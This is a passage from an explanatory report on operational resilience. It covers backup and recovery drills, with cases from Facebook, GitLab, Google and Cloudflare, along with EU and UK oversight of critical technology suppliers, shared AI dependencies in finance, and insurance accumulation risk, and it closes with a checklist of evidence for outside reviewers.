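Tests of AI agents have a similar gap. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a proposal for insuring them, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) observe that security testers overwhelmingly examine one agent at a time, which can miss harmful instructions that pass from agent to agent. They want insurers to carry out or require chaos testing where it applies.

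### Recovery drills and backups

A recovery drill tests people as well as software. For years, Facebook had held drills that took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. On 4 October 2021, a faulty maintenance command disconnected all its data centres. Facebook said its engineers had learned from the drills how to bring services back without overloading them. But no drill had simulated the loss of the whole network between data centres, and the outage lasted about six hours.

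The only good test of a backup is to restore it. On 31 January 2017 a GitLab engineer accidentally deleted the company's main database. GitLab then found that it had no regular backups, because the backup program was the wrong version for the database and had been failing. The program had sent warnings by e-mail, but the mail system had rejected them. GitLab recovered from a copy that an engineer had made six hours earlier for another purpose. It lost the changes made since then, which affected about 5,000 projects and 700 new user accounts.

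A restoration test should measure how long recovery takes and how much recent data is missing. Copying 10 terabytes at 200 megabytes a second takes about 14 hours, even from a perfect backup. The test should also start from empty machines, since attackers may have tampered with the existing ones. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international watchdog, raised this in an August 2026 letter to finance ministers, which refers to restoring critical systems and data from "bare metal" (Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). At least one backup also needs separate passwords, or whoever deletes the live data can delete every backup too.

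### Recovery tools that need the failed system

An emergency exercise can reveal recovery tools that depend on the system they are meant to repair. Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* describes an extreme case from 2012, when the company's internal password manager failed and restarting it required a smart card from a safe. An engineer in Australia couldn't open the safe because the combination was in the password manager. A colleague in California had memorised the combination of another safe, but the card from it didn't seem to work. The Australians drilled their safe open, but their cards failed too, and it took another hour for the engineers to realise that they had been inserting the cards the wrong way up.

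Cloudflare had the same kind of problem during its outages of November and December 2025. It protects its internal tools with its own security products, and in both outages these kept staff from the tools they needed for the repair. Some customers were locked out too, because Cloudflare's login page uses Turnstile, its test for telling people from bots, and Turnstile went down on 18 November. Customers who weren't already logged in and had no access token for their programs couldn't change their settings, for example to send their traffic around Cloudflare.

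Cloudflare already had emergency access, but only a handful of people could use it and it opened few tools. Cloudflare has since checked which tools its engineers need in an outage and built backup ways to log in to 18 key services. Small teams practised first, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 staff took part in a drill across the engineering department. A new communications team also practised keeping customers informed. The drill is good evidence that many engineers have now tried the backup access, but weaker evidence that the next recovery will be fast, because Cloudflare hasn't published how long the tasks took or what failed.

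To find such loops, a company can list every recovery step and what it needs, including the chat program, the phone list and the door locks. It can then cross out everything that needs the failed system and check whether the remaining steps still work.

Emergency access also gives attackers another way in. Suppose each person who holds it has a 0.1% chance a year of having it stolen, and a 50% chance of answering a call at night within ten minutes.

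| People with access | Chance of a theft in a year | Chance that nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 18% | Almost zero |

Having ten people with access instead of three nearly removes the chance that nobody answers, but expanding the group to 200 mostly adds opportunities for theft. A company with many services may still need many people because nobody can repair everything, but each person needs access only to the services they know.

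After its 2021 outage, Facebook said that tight security had slowed the repair but that the everyday protection was worth it. That tradeoff is harder to accept for a hospital than for a social network. Companies can avoid much of the conflict between security and fast repair by limiting what emergency access allows. An engineer who has to undo a release or redirect traffic rarely needs to read customers' data. The access can also expire after an hour, require a second person's approval and set off an alarm whenever anyone uses it. The approval and the alarm have to work without the main login service, and a drill should test both.

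### Suppliers that no customer can test

A bank can rehearse losing its cloud supplier, but it can't switch off part of AWS to test which other banks would fail. Financial regulators have begun to supervise such suppliers directly. Outside suppliers caused a third of the failures covered by the EU's first annual report on serious technology incidents in finance (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

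The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. The EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities collected these registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The registers gave them the start of a dependency map for the whole industry, which they used in November 2025 to designate 19 suppliers as critical, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes that the list also includes data centre and network companies and makers of specialist financial software.

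The UK's regime for critical third parties comes from a 2023 law. HM Treasury (2024) traces it to a 2021 warning by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee about reliance on a few suppliers. The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

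| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Designated suppliers | 19 | 9 |
| Who chooses them | The three European authorities | The Treasury |
| Who supervises them | A lead overseer for each supplier | The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), jointly |
| Main powers | Request information, investigate, inspect and recommend changes, with fines in some circumstances | Gather information, assess resilience, and make and enforce rules |
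| Specialist AI developers on the list | None | None |

The UK can make rules for suppliers, which is formally a stronger power than the EU's power to recommend. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national regulators in the EU can, as a last resort, tell financial firms to suspend their use of that supplier. Suspending the use of a cloud company that hundreds of banks depend on could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, also report doubts about how much control the EU will have over cloud companies.

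Both regimes are limited in scope. The UK regime covers only the systemic services that a supplier provides to finance, according to the government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, so designating a cloud company doesn't necessarily bring every AI model it sells under oversight. Designated suppliers must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans under both regimes.

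The UK regime is so new that regulators are still asking who should pay for it. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for replies.

AI developers may be the next to come under direct supervision. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, EU officials said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining, but there is no timetable. Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026) reports that a UK parliamentary committee had already urged the Treasury to designate AI suppliers as well as cloud suppliers.

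### What financial authorities say about shared AI

A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of the systems that UK financial firms rated as highly important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). That figure doesn't show how many of the systems rely on the same supplier.

The Bank of England warns in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, that AI is deepening the connections between financial firms through common technologies and suppliers. European Central Bank research published eight days earlier found that a shared technology could expose firms to the same risks even when they used it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). A bank's fraud checks and an asset manager's trading could therefore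 go wrong at the same time if both relied on the same technology.

In his letter, Bailey called the effect of AI on cyber risk the most immediate concern for the global financial system. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) quotes his advice to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Seers reported for Reuters that he also warned that dependence on a handful of technology companies could undermine confidence in markets. Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England, so his warning and the Bank's are not fully independent.

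These warnings are based mainly on surveys, recent incidents and reasoning about what could happen. No failure at an AI supplier has yet caused a financial crisis, and none of these bodies has measured how large such a crisis would be. Joint tests could provide some of the missing evidence. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade association, the Bank of England is considering AI scenarios for its existing tests of financial firms, with an emphasis on disruption to many firms at once.

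### When one event triggers many insurance claims

Insurers also have reason to find out which components their customers share, because a single failure can trigger claims on many policies. The chance of this happening is called accumulation risk. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay about $10 million a year, and if the claims are independent, it will rarely pay more than $20 million. But if 300 of the customers use the same AI model and one fault in it leads to a claim from each, the insurer owes $300 million at once.

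Trout and colleagues estimate that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. That figure is probably only a rough guide, because Trout and colleagues also say that nobody systematically tracks the share of AI agents that rely on these three suppliers. Three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking. Losses can also accumulate without a technical failure. If a court rules that companies are liable for their agents' mistakes, thousands of companies could face claims.

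They also give reasons why one fault might not reach everyone. Each supplier offers several families of models, and most developers keep a second supplier ready. Engineers replace large parts of the technology every few months, which gives hidden flaws less time to build up.

For now, insurers limit accumulation risk by excluding large outages at AI model suppliers and capping payments in the tens of millions of dollars. A company may therefore have the least cover for the outage with the largest blast radius. As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older kinds of policy where it's unclear whether AI is covered. Insurers could be liable for losses they never priced, and customers could find they weren't covered.

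Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool records of incidents, map what their customers share and estimate the losses from specific disasters. Many of the contributors work for insurers or for a company that underwrites AI risks, so they would benefit from a larger market. But insurers have good reason to measure the damage carefully, because they pay for part of it.

### Insured losses and total losses

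Insurance payments can greatly understate the damage. After CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024, the insurance company Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had lost $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that loss, about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses worldwide at $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion. Both firms published their figures within days of the outage, so the figures come from models rather than actual claims.

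The gap comes mostly from the terms of the policies. Imagine a company that loses $200,000 an hour during a 72-hour outage, or $14.4 million in total. Its policy excludes the first 12 hours, which leaves $12 million. The company bears the next $2 million itself, and the policy pays at most $5 million of the remaining $10 million. The insurer therefore covers about 35% of the loss. If the outage had lasted ten hours, the company would have lost $2 million and received nothing.

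Some companies have no such insurance, and some policies cover attacks but not accidents. Even the $5.4 billion leaves out smaller companies, firms outside the United States and passengers who missed their flights. The total loss is a better guide to how much society should spend on containment than the insured loss, which mainly shows whether insurers can afford to pay.

### Evidence an outside reviewer should ask for

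- The current dependency map, with its date, its "unknown" entries and the corrections that engineers made after the latest incident.
- The prediction for each boundary test, written before the test, next to the measured result. The record should say whether the test used the live system and how busy it was.
- Tests that failed, and proof that engineers repeated them after the repair. A company with no failed tests has probably chosen easy ones.
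- The share of users that each outage in the past two years affected. If a company has ten cells but its outages keep affecting half its users, the cells aren't containing them.
- A recent restoration from backup onto empty machines, including how long it took and how much data was missing.
- A recovery drill in which staff had to work without the normal login service, chat program and internal documents.
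- The number of people with emergency access, what each of them can reach, and a log of every use.
- The results of the last switch to each backup supplier, with the share of normal work it handled and the infrastructure it shares with the main one.
- For AI agents, the limits that software enforces on spending and permissions, and the results of tests with several agents working together.
- The exclusions, waiting periods and payment caps in the company's insurance for supplier outages.
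- For a supplier under EU or UK oversight, the exact services that the oversight covers and any test results the supplier will share with customers.
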